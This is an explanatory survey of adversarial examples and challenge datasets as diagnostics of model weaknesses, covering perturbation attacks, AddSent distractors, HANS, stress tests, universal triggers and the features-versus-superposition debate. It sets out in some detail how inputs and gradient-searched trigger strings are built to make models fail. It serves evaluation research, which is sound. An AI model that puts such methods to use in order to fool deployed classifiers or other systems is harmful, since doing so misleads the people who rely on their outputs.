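# Adversarial examples as diagnostics of persistent weaknesses in trained models

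## Adversarial test data and the question it raises

An adversarial example is an input that someone builds or selects because a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer is clear to people. A challenge dataset is a collection of adversarial examples aimed at one suspected weakness, such as poor handling of negation or misspelt words. Researchers build these datasets because a model can score well on an ordinary test without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

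### Training, testing and fine-tuning

A model is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means feeding it examples with known answers, measuring how far off its outputs are, and shifting the parameters slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times. The score on those same examples is a poor guide to quality, since a model with enough parameters can memorise them. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, trained a simple classifier that reached 99.7% accuracy on its training data and 78.2% on new examples. To measure performance on new examples, researchers set aside a held-out test set before training begins. They usually also set aside a development set, which they use to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

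Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data, starting from its existing parameters. The new data is often a few hundred examples, where the original training used hundreds of thousands. Researchers commonly use fine-tuning to adapt a model to a new task or to repair a fault.

Held-out test sets, however, normally come from the same source as the training data, with the same workers, instructions and kinds of text. If the training data contain a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the answer there but not in general, the test set probably contains it too, in which case relying on the shortcut doesn't lower a model's score.

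### The two tasks behind the early evidence

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. "Entailment" means the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, "contradiction" means it must be false, and "neutral" means it could be either. Bowman and colleagues gave crowdworkers photo captions and asked them to write one new sentence of each kind. Their instructions gave examples for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false. The resulting dataset, SNLI, has 550,152 pairs for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing.

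Captions are short and concrete, which makes the task easier than it sounds. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore took premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. Their dataset, MultiNLI, has 392,702 training pairs from five of the genres. The "matched" test covers these same genres, and the "mismatched" test covers new ones. Four extra workers relabelled every development and test pair, and the majority label became the official one. Individual workers agreed with it 88.7% of the time, so even the original data contain some doubtful cases. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) still uses the task to examine how two small current models, Phi-4 Mini and Qwen3-8B, process negation.

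The other task is reading comprehension. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a stretch of text from the paragraph. For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", a model must pick out the word "gravity" from a passage on meteorology. Exact match counts only answers identical to a reference answer. The F1 score gives partial credit by combining precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference words that the model found), as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model answers "monsoon trough", precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/4, because "the" is not counted. F1 is then about 0.67, while the exact match score is zero.

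By mid-2017 the best system on SQuAD had an F1 of 84.7%, against 91.2% for people. Taken at face value, machines could nearly read.

### Four ways to make adversarial data

**Optimised perturbation.** Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for barely perceptible changes to an image that maximised a network's error. They found that the same change could also fool a different network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step:

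x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the error measure used in training. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the error, and the method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. In a linear unit with n inputs and an average weight of size m, these changes add up to shift the output by εmn, which can be large when n is in the thousands even if ε is too small to see. On handwritten digits, with an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is visible but leaves the digits readable, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

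**Rule-based rewriting.** Changes to text are visible, and a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning, so researchers write rules whose effect on the correct answer they know in advance, such as swapping two neighbouring letters so that "the" becomes "teh". Rewriting test items still exposes failures in more recent models. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that rewording ARC, a set of school science questions, lowered the scores of two instruction-following models with 7 billion parameters by 6 to 10 points.

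In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) showed crowdworkers a passage and a target label and asked them to write a hypothesis that a model would mislabel. The workers saw the model's output after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. One passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which the model labelled as entailment when the correct label was contradiction. Other people then checked the labels. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.68% of examples, but the checkers confirmed a model error on only 18.33% of all examples. *Beat the AI* (2020) used the same method for reading comprehension, accepting only questions that the model answered wrongly.

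Researchers can build adversarial test data by filtering a pool of candidates for those that mislead a model. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs of dragonflies and, without altering any, deleted those on which a standard network, ResNet-50, was right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. That left 8,925. An automatic step that limited repeated kinds of confusion cut these to 1,452, from which they picked 80 clear images by hand. A different network scored about 2% on the full collection, which covers 200 kinds of object, although ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal images of the same classes. The researchers put human accuracy at about 90%. *SWAG* (2018) describes a similar method for text, in which wrong options in a multiple-choice dataset were repeatedly replaced if a classifier spotted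 them, with ones that misled it. The result depends heavily on the pool. *HellaSwag* (2019) reports that when a stronger model, BERT, did the filtering, its accuracy never fell below roughly 75% because SWAG's machine-written endings remained so unlike human writing.

The meaning of a low score depends on which of these methods produced the test data. Nie and colleagues' first test set contained only verified failures of one BERT model, so that model scored 0% by design, and only other models' scores are informative. Filtering also builds in a low score for the model used to filter, and it has a bias of its own. A rule that rewrites every item, whether or not the model fails on it, does not fix the score in advance. For a related reason, *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of the field, lists "stress tests" of particular phenomena separately from "adversarial evaluation", which aims to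 fool a target model.

### How the stress tests work

For *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues sampled 100 errors that the best sentence-encoding model on MultiNLI had made on familiar genres, and sorted them by apparent cause. Misleading word overlap between premise and hypothesis accounted for 29%, negation for 13%, missing world knowledge for 12%, and several smaller categories for a few percent each. They could find no cause for the other 26%. They then wrote programs that produce many examples for six of the suspected weaknesses.

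Three of the six tests rely on one logical rule. If a premise p entails a hypothesis h, it also entails "h and T", where T is any statement that is always true. The same holds for contradiction and neutrality, and for adding T to the premise. So the researchers could add such a statement to every pair in the development set and keep the original label. For example, "The country's history has been turbulent" became "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true".

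| Test | How the program makes an example | Accuracy of the best original model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original matched pairs) | No change | 74.2% |
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47.2% |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 39.5% |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | 48.2% |
| Spelling error | Swaps two letters in a hypothesis word, or replaces one with its keyboard neighbour | 51.1% |
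| Antonymy | Pairs a sentence with a copy in which an antonym replaces one word; the label is always contradiction | 15.1% |
| Numerical reasoning | Changes a number in a sentence from an algebra problem, or adds "more than" or "less than" | 21.2% |

Random guessing would give 33% accuracy. Bad labels cannot explain most of these losses. Human annotators agreed with the official label on 91% of the word-overlap pairs they checked and 85% of the length-mismatch pairs, close to the agreement on ordinary MultiNLI. At least two of three annotators agreed with the automatic label on 86% of the antonym samples and 91% of the number samples.

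### How Adversarial SQuAD works

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that reading systems were overstable, meaning that they treated a sentence that merely shared words with the question as if it answered the question. This is the opposite of the fault studied in image research, where a classifier that changes its answer because of invisible noise is oversensitive.

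Their main method, AddSent, adds one distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph, in four steps:

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement with about 50 hand-written rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
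4. Have crowdworkers repair the grammar, and have others throw out any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the true answer.

The program then tries each surviving sentence on the model and keeps the most damaging one. In the best-known example, a paragraph names John Elway as the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The added sentence reads "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a model that had answered correctly changes its answer to Jeff Dean.

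AddSent lowered the average F1 of sixteen published systems from 75.4% to 36.4%, partly because it picks the worst sentence for each model. A variant called AddOneSent picks an approved sentence at random, without querying the model, and the systems average about 46.6% on it. People scored 92.6% on the original questions and 89.2% under AddOneSent. For four of the systems, 96.6% of the wrong answers under AddSent came from the added sentence, which fits the suspicion of overstability well.

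Distractors remain a standard tool. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) prompts a language model to write a long distracting document that makes a problem harder while leaving its correct answer unchanged. This is the same validity rule Jia and Liang used, but without the hand-written grammar. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that distractors in maths word problems lowered the scores of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, by 14.2 to 19.9 points. With images, *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) finds that wrong answers mention the distractor much more often than correct ones.

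### The performance gap

The performance gap is a model's accuracy on the original test set minus its accuracy on the challenge test set, before anyone attempts a repair. Suppose a model labels 160 of 200 original pairs correctly, and 110 of the same 200 after a rule has rewritten them. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 55%, a gap of 25 percentage points. The gap is a net figure, so the model may have lost 50 correct labels and gained none, or lost 60 and gained 10.

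Gaps from different challenge datasets are hard to compare. The word-overlap test only adds words to the original MultiNLI pairs, so those words must account for its 27-point gap in the table above. The numerical test has a 53-point gap, but its sentences come from algebra problems, so some of that gap might come from the unfamiliar text rather than the numbers.

The name of a test does not establish why models fail it. Naik and colleagues designed the negation test on the theory that "not" pushes models towards answering "contradiction". When they examined the errors, they found that wrong "neutral" answers had become more common, but wrong "contradiction" answers had not. They suggested that adding words mattered more than the negation because it made the two sentences less alike.

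The gap is also a poor predictor of which weaknesses will persist. In 2018, InferSent, a sentence encoder from the previous year, had a gap of 55.9 points on antonymy and 23.5 on negation. Nie and colleagues later tested RoBERTa, a much stronger model, after training it on several inference datasets, including their own, and doing some tuning on the development portions of the stress tests. Its antonymy gap was only 5.1 points, but its negation gap was 28.8, wider than InferSent's, even though its accuracy on the negation test was higher (62.2% versus 46.8%).

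Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, asked whether a model's failure on adversarial test data comes from its training data, the model itself, or both. To find out, they fine-tuned models on a few challenge examples, which closed some performance gaps and left others almost unchanged. A gap alone shows that the model fails, but not why or whether the failure will last.

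## Four explanations of a failure

A model trained for natural language inference receives the premise "the lawyer saw the actor" and the hypothesis "the actor saw the lawyer", and labels the pair as entailment. The label is wrong because the lawyer could have seen the actor without the actor seeing the lawyer. Four faults could produce this answer, and each needs a different repair.

Models often made this mistake in 2019. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI had learned a shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. They used templates to generate HANS, a challenge dataset with 10,000 pairs for this shortcut and 10,000 for each of two narrower versions. The shortcut gives the wrong label for half the pairs. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object,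 as in the lawyer example, while guessing would have scored 50%.

### One wrong answer, four causes

A data blind spot is a failure caused by training data that lacked the relevant kind of case. MultiNLI comes close to having such a gap. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could get those pairs right with a second shortcut about the word "not" and still ignore word order.

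A failure comes from a missing ability when the model cannot represent or compute what the case requires. Decomposable Attention, another model in the HANS experiment, matches words across the two sentences with no information about their order. It therefore cannot distinguish the lawyer pair from "the lawyer saw the actor" followed by an exact copy of itself, which is a true entailment. It has to give both pairs the same label, so it gets one of them wrong no matter how many training examples are added. Usually, some setting of the parameters would work, but the trained model is so far from it that it could gain the ability only with much more training.

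A failure can come from an unused ability, where the model represents the needed information but does not apply it to the task. BERT is a likely example, because the same version had done well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object.

A faulty test produces failures through wrong labels, biased selection or irrelevant demands. For example, "The lawyer met the actor" entails "The actor met the lawyer", so a program that swapped nouns to create false conclusions, without checking the verb, would mark correct answers as errors. The right label can also be unclear. Given "The actor was helped by the judge", the claim that the actor helped the judge could be labeled "neutral", because the sentence leaves this open, or "contradiction", because many readers would infer that the actor did not. McCoy and colleagues merged the two labels into "non-entailment"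 so that a model would not be penalized for choosing either.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what a researcher should see under each explanation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as which noun is the subject, from the numbers a model computes between its input and output.

| Explanation | More training examples of swaps | Probe for who saw whom | Rewording the pair | People on the same test |
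|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data blind spot | A modest number repairs the failure, including for new nouns and verbs | Could go either way | Familiar wordings help; rare ones do not | Do well |
| Missing ability | Little change, or memorised answers that do not carry over to new pairs | Fails | The failure survives every wording | Do well |
| Unused ability | A few examples are enough | Succeeds | Some wording or instruction brings out the right answer | Do well |
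| Faulty test | The model learns the test's quirks and may get worse on the original data | Usually succeeds | The failure disappears when the wording removes the ambiguity | Disagree with the official labels, or fail too |

Human performance can distinguish a faulty test from the other three explanations, but it can't distinguish those three from one another. Training on more data does little to distinguish a blind spot from an unused ability, since the model should recover quickly in either case. A probe helps with that distinction, but it shows only that the information is present, and the model may be unable to use it.

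Another option is to hand the model part of the answer. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* makes this precise for models that process images as well as text. For a task X with prerequisite tasks Pa(X), *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) defines capability as

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

where X = 1 means success and A is what the researcher supplies about the prerequisites: nothing, the correct answers or false ones. Suppose a model fails on the lawyer pair unaided, but succeeds when told outright that the lawyer did the seeing and that nobody has reported what the actor saw. The fault then probably lies in reading the sentence, and the step from facts to label is sound.

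Several explanations can hold at once. SPINN, a model that receives each sentence with its grammatical structure already marked, did much better than two others on the narrower HANS shortcuts, although all three had the same training data. The data therefore contained some signal against those shortcuts, but only SPINN's design could use it. Either more data or a different design might have helped the other two models, so it makes little sense to ask whether the data or the design was to blame.

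One wrong answer is not enough for this kind of diagnosis. A single failure may come from ambiguous wording, unstable text generation or a mistake in the program that reads the answers (*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, 2026).

### Competence and performance

Psychologists met the same problem long before machine learning researchers did. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when asked to show that knowledge. English speakers get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because their working memory is limited, even though they know the grammar.

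Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should judge machine failures by the same standard as failures by babies and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But they stare longer when psychologists show them an object floating in mid-air, which suggests that they do expect it to fall and merely have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees, too, might fail to learn speech only because their vocal tracts are unsuitable, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because signing does not require a vocal tract, a missing ability became the more likely explanation.

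Some machine failures look like the babies' case. Image classifiers that had to pick from a fixed list of labels once labelled strange patterns of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle" with high confidence, which no person would do unprompted. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similarly restricted choice, people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Having to choose a label therefore caused at least part of the apparent difference. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses "anthropofabulation" for the related error of scoring a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do.

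Other failures look more like Nim's. Nine convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, performed at or near chance at judging whether two abstract shapes were the same or different, even after training on the task. People find it trivial. Neither poor eyesight nor a restricted choice of labels explains the gap, and Firestone treats it as a real difference in competence, at least for networks of that kind.

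A third case is harder to classify. Many networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as "elephant". Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images in which texture no longer predicted the object, and those networks labeled the picture "cat". Firestone concludes that such networks could classify by shape all along and that their original training had never required it. But the researchers had to retrain the networks to show this, so the result is equally consistent with the new training having created the ability.

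### What it means for a model to have an ability

The simplest definition that respects Chomsky's distinction is that a model can do a task if it succeeds reliably with some prompt and some way of sampling its output. Failure under one prompt is then only weak evidence that the model can't do the task. But success can be a coincidence. A model told to reply "57" to everything will answer 23 plus 34 correctly every time without doing the addition.

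Philosophers often analyse a person's ability to do something as meaning that they would do it if they tried. The same analysis can apply to models if "trying" is replaced with something that doesn't depend on intentions. On one version, a model has an ability if, under some conditions, its output is reliably correct whenever the output is best explained as directed at the task. A behavioural test of whether an output is directed at the task is that it should change when someone changes a part of the input that matters to the task, and stay the same when they change a part that doesn't.

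In the lawyer example, replacing "lawyer" with "judge" in both sentences should not change the label, but swapping the two nouns in the hypothesis should. A model that relies on word overlap keeps the same label in both cases, which is right for the replacement and wrong for the swap. Its answers are therefore not attempts at inference, so its correct answers on the ordinary test set are no evidence that it can do inference and, less obviously, its wrong answers on HANS are no evidence that it can't. If every answer comes from the shortcut, the researcher has no answers that measure inference and must try another prompt or look inside the model.

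The conditional also works poorly when developers have trained a model so thoroughly to refuse a task that no prompt can get the model to do it. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, even though for practical purposes it has lost the ability.

Recent definitions set performance thresholds and don't refer to whether the model is trying. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if average performance across questions and prompts is well above a baseline and survives minor rewording. It calls a capability "latent" if only prompting or direct adjustment of the model's internal activity can bring it out, and "absent" if it needs explicit training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the model's probability of solving a given problem. If that probability is close to zero, the problem is effectively impossible for the model, and if it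 is above a chosen threshold, the problem is reliably solvable. Between those levels, success is unstable.

These definitions classify some real cases differently. A model might label noun swaps correctly under only one of twenty prompts. Under the simplest definition, it has the ability if that prompt works reliably and the success is not a coincidence, but under the averaging definition the ability is latent at best. So whether a failure counts as "missing" or "unused" depends partly on which definition the researcher picked.

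### Was it there before fine-tuning?

Suppose that no prompt works, but fifty training examples do. Was the ability in the model beforehand?

The first argument for yes is that fifty labelled pairs can hardly teach English grammar, so the model must already have known most of what it needed. Direct evidence also shows that prior knowledge speeds learning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed language models as they learned the identifiers that a medical catalogue assigns to its terms. Where the original model had latent knowledge of a term, the early learning rate was 21.1% per pass through the training data, compared with 9.7% for the other terms. The models had finished learning the latent terms by the tenth pass but were still learning others up to the twentieth.

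One argument for answering no is that fine-tuning changes the parameters, so strictly speaking the model that passes the test is not the one that failed it. Learning quickly also doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, since a chess player who has never heard of castling can learn the rule in a minute. And the fifty examples may have taught something much simpler than grammar, such as "if the same words come in a different order, don't answer entailment".

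Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn the dispute into a measurement. If a model gives the correct label a probability p, that label costs −log₂ p bits to encode: one bit when p is 1/2, about 0.1 bits when p is 0.93. Their excess description length is

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(θ*)

The sum adds up the model's loss on each of the n training labels, measured just before the model learns from that example. L(θ*) is the average loss on a new label after training. Suppose two models both start at 1 bit per label and end at 0.1, over 100 examples. If one drops to 0.1 after ten examples, its total is 10 + 9 − 10 = 9 bits. If the other drops after eighty, its total is 80 + 2 − 10 = 72 bits. Both start and end with the same loss, but the second took in eight times as much usable information from the data.

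A low figure makes it more plausible that the ability was already there, but does not prove it. Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that a single example can rule out many rival rules at once, and some of the early improvement may come from learning the answer format. They also define the measure only by how well the model predicts labels, so it cannot show what the model represented beforehand.

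*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making reachable behaviour more likely from extending what the model can reach. That distinction seems right, but "reachable" needs a stated limit on effort, such as one prompt, a thousand attempts or fifty examples. Whether a behaviour was reachable can be tested only once that limit is set. If a researcher reports that fifty examples were enough, the finding holds whether the change is called elicitation or creation.

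### When the failure comes from a useful cue

All four explanations assume that something has gone wrong. One experiment on images puts that in doubt.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an adversary makes the worst small change δ allowed, meaning that the average of the minimum of y · f(x + δ) is also above zero. They claim that ordinary photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust, that people can't see these features, and that adversarial perturbations work by flipping them.

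To test this they built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on normal images.
2. Take an image, say of a dog, and choose a different class as the target, say "cat".
3. Alter the image imperceptibly until the classifier answers "cat".
4. Store the altered image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
5. Repeat for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on normal images with their true labels.

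In one version they drew the target class at random. In the other they gave each true class a fixed target, so they labeled every dog "cat". They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and a restricted version of the larger ImageNet collection.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
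| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The fixed-target result is more striking, even though its accuracy is lower, because a network that learned from what people can see in those images would call every normal dog a cat and score close to zero. The 43.7% must come from the invisible alterations, so they must contain patterns that are associated with real cats.

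This fits none of the four explanations well. The training data contained the relevant cue, and the network could compute and use it. The test labels are correct by human standards. The cue isn't quite a shortcut either, because it still predicts the right answer in new photographs and fails only when someone tampers with them. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon", meaning that the network is wrong only relative to a human idea of which images are alike. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that such features are more than overfitting and argues that the field needs a theory of artifacts to decide when relying on them is legitimate. Whatever its origin, the sensitivity may be harmless in a program that sorts holiday photographs but is a defect in one that reads road signs.

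The replies narrowed the claim. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that traces of visible features can leak into the altered images and account for a little of the accuracy in the random-target version. This objection is weaker against the fixed-target version, where visible features point to the wrong class.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples without features useful for classifying normal images. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still gave the right answer. These perturbations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas standard perturbations fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with the new perturbations, the network trained on them scored 2.5% on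 normal images because it had learned to associate the images' visible content with the wrong labels.

Even with standard perturbations, the replication was less clear-cut than the original. Under a limit on the change to each pixel, the new network gave 23.7% of normal images their true label and 40.4% the label that had been paired with their visible content in training. Under a limit on the total change, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. How strongly the invisible patterns influence the network's labels evidently depends on how the researcher sets up the attack.

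Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also took Nakkiran's result as support, since the perturbations that failed to transfer between networks were the same ones from which networks learned nothing. Both points are fair. The exchange rules out any general verdict on whether adversarial examples are defects.

### Interference between features

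More recent work looks for the cause inside the network. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions to hold them, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. The features then have to share directions, so activating one slightly activates others. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network reads feature j as

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

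Interference is the sum of what other active features add to a feature's reading because they overlap with it. Few features are active on a normal image, so interference stays small, but an adversary can activate many at once. If a hundred features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the "cat" reading, although no single change is noticeable.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this with toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition generally made the networks easier to fool, and training them on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. They also reinterpret the mislabelling experiment, arguing that the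 perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that the network really uses, which is why another network can learn from them.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated which perturbation should do the most damage in a simple network and compared it with the ones that a standard attack finds. They matched closely, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The theory also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on uncorrelated data arranged their features differently, and attacks transferred between them 5% of the time. Strong correlations in the data forced nearly identical arrangements and raised the rate to 98%.

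The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, interference predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well when the last layer before the output had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, and they leave room for other causes.

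Both accounts trace transfer between networks to patterns in the data, but they disagree about what makes a feature brittle. For Ilyas and colleagues, it is how the feature behaves in the images themselves. On the superposition account, the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which directions it shares with other features. If the superposition account is right, this kind of failure is closest to a missing ability, because the network represents each feature but has too few dimensions to keep them separate. Training on more ordinary photographs of dogs would then help little, while a wider layer might help a lot.

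## How a failure is shown to be systematic

A failure is systematic if someone can state a rule that predicts it on new inputs. One such rule is that when a hypothesis reuses only words from the premise but does not follow from it, the model will still answer "entailment". To test a rule R, a researcher takes inputs that played no part in forming it and compares two error rates:

P(error | R applies) and P(error | R does not apply)

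The further the first exceeds the second, the better the rule predicts the failure.

A failure is systematic if it follows a rule that predicts which inputs the model will get wrong, even if those inputs are rare. The 261 training pairs in MultiNLI that contradict the word-overlap shortcut are less than 0.1% of the total, so a model could get every such pair wrong and barely lower its score on a test set with the same proportion of them. A model that misses a fifth of its questions fails often, but the failure isn't systematic if nobody can predict which questions it will miss.

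A search can also turn up failures by luck. Suppose a model errs at random on one prompt in a thousand. A search through 100,000 prompts will find about 100 errors. The 50 worst will look alarming, but the model would answer nearly all of those prompts correctly if asked again.

### Predicting errors from a shortcut

The most direct test of whether a failure is systematic is to state the rule the model may be following, then build inputs on which that rule gives the wrong answer. For HANS, McCoy and colleagues stated three shortcuts that a model could learn from MultiNLI, each a special case of the one before.

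| Shortcut | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | Premise and hypothesis where this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

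For each shortcut, they wrote five templates where it gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs per template. They chose nouns that were all plausible as subjects and objects, so a model could not reject a swapped sentence merely for being implausible, as it could with "the book read the student". Every verb appeared at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each construction that the test required.

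Each cell in the table below shows accuracy first on examples where the shortcut gives the right label, then on examples where it gives the wrong one. Guessing would score 50% on both. ESIM is a network that processes the words in order.

| Model | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99% / 1% | 100% / 2% | 97% / 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% / 1% | 100% / 2% | 99% / 1% |
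| SPINN | 67% | 96% / 2% | 96% / 6% | 93% / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% / 16% | 99% / 4% | 98% / 16% |

On HANS, BERT was nearly always right where the shortcut gave the correct answer and usually wrong where it didn't. This pattern shows that BERT wasn't guessing, even though its six accuracy figures average 55%, close to what guessing would produce.

Some of the pairs are hard for people too. Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy, but crowdworkers averaged 76%, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study. The crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so the shortcuts are unlikely to explain their mistakes.

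The rule is too coarse for some cases. BERT was right about half the time when the hypothesis repeated the clause after a word such as "if" or "unless", but never when it repeated the main clause. A model that answered "entailment" to any unfamiliar, template-like pair would also get similar scores, because every HANS hypothesis consists of words from its premise. Ruling out that explanation requires an experiment that changes the cue and keeps the rest of the input the same.

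### One trigger, many inputs

Many adversarial searches tailor a change to each input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked instead for a universal trigger, a short string that pushes a model towards the same wrong answer whatever input it accompanies. A working trigger amounts to a rule: add this word, and the model will answer "contradiction". They looked for the trigger t that minimises

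the average over inputs x of L(ỹ, f(t; x))

where f is the model, ỹ is the wrong answer they want, and L measures how far the model's output is from ỹ. They started with a filler such as "the", used the gradient to estimate which replacement words would lower the average most, swapped in the best candidates and repeated. They searched on development data and scored the triggers on test data, so a trigger had to work on new inputs.

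On SNLI, adding the single word "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis cut ESIM's accuracy on entailed pairs from 89.5% to 0.03%. The same word cut accuracy to 0.5% for a version of Decomposable Attention that the researchers had not used in their search for such words. Adding "nobody" arguably changes what many hypotheses mean, or leaves them with no clear meaning, so the official label is doubtful. This objection is weaker for "championship", which cut accuracy below 1% for all three models they tested.

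The training data explain much of the effect. Wallace and colleagues ranked words by how much more often they occur with a given label than chance would predict, and "nobody" ranked highest. They then chose three words that ranked highly for contradiction ("no", "tv" and "naked") without running the search. Each one cut Decomposable Attention's accuracy on entailed pairs to below 4%.

Contradiction pairs were much harder to attack, with average losses of only 8 to 19 points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models tend to predict "entailment" when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot add words that match every premise. If so, the models resist this attack because of the same shortcut that makes them fail on HANS.

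For SQuAD, researchers chose a false answer and searched for words to put around it. A string containing "new york" made one reading system give that answer to 46.7% of "where" questions. When they replaced "new york" with "los angeles", the figure was 49.2%, so the surrounding words worked with more than one answer. The string succeeded less than 10% of the time on three other systems. Word frequencies in the training data explained little of the effect on SQuAD, so a trigger can reveal a predictable failure without identifying its cause.

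The strings are often gibberish. One, "zoning tapping fiennes", lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. According to *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), simple checks can detect such strings. That makes them less useful to an attacker, but they still show what the classifier responds to.

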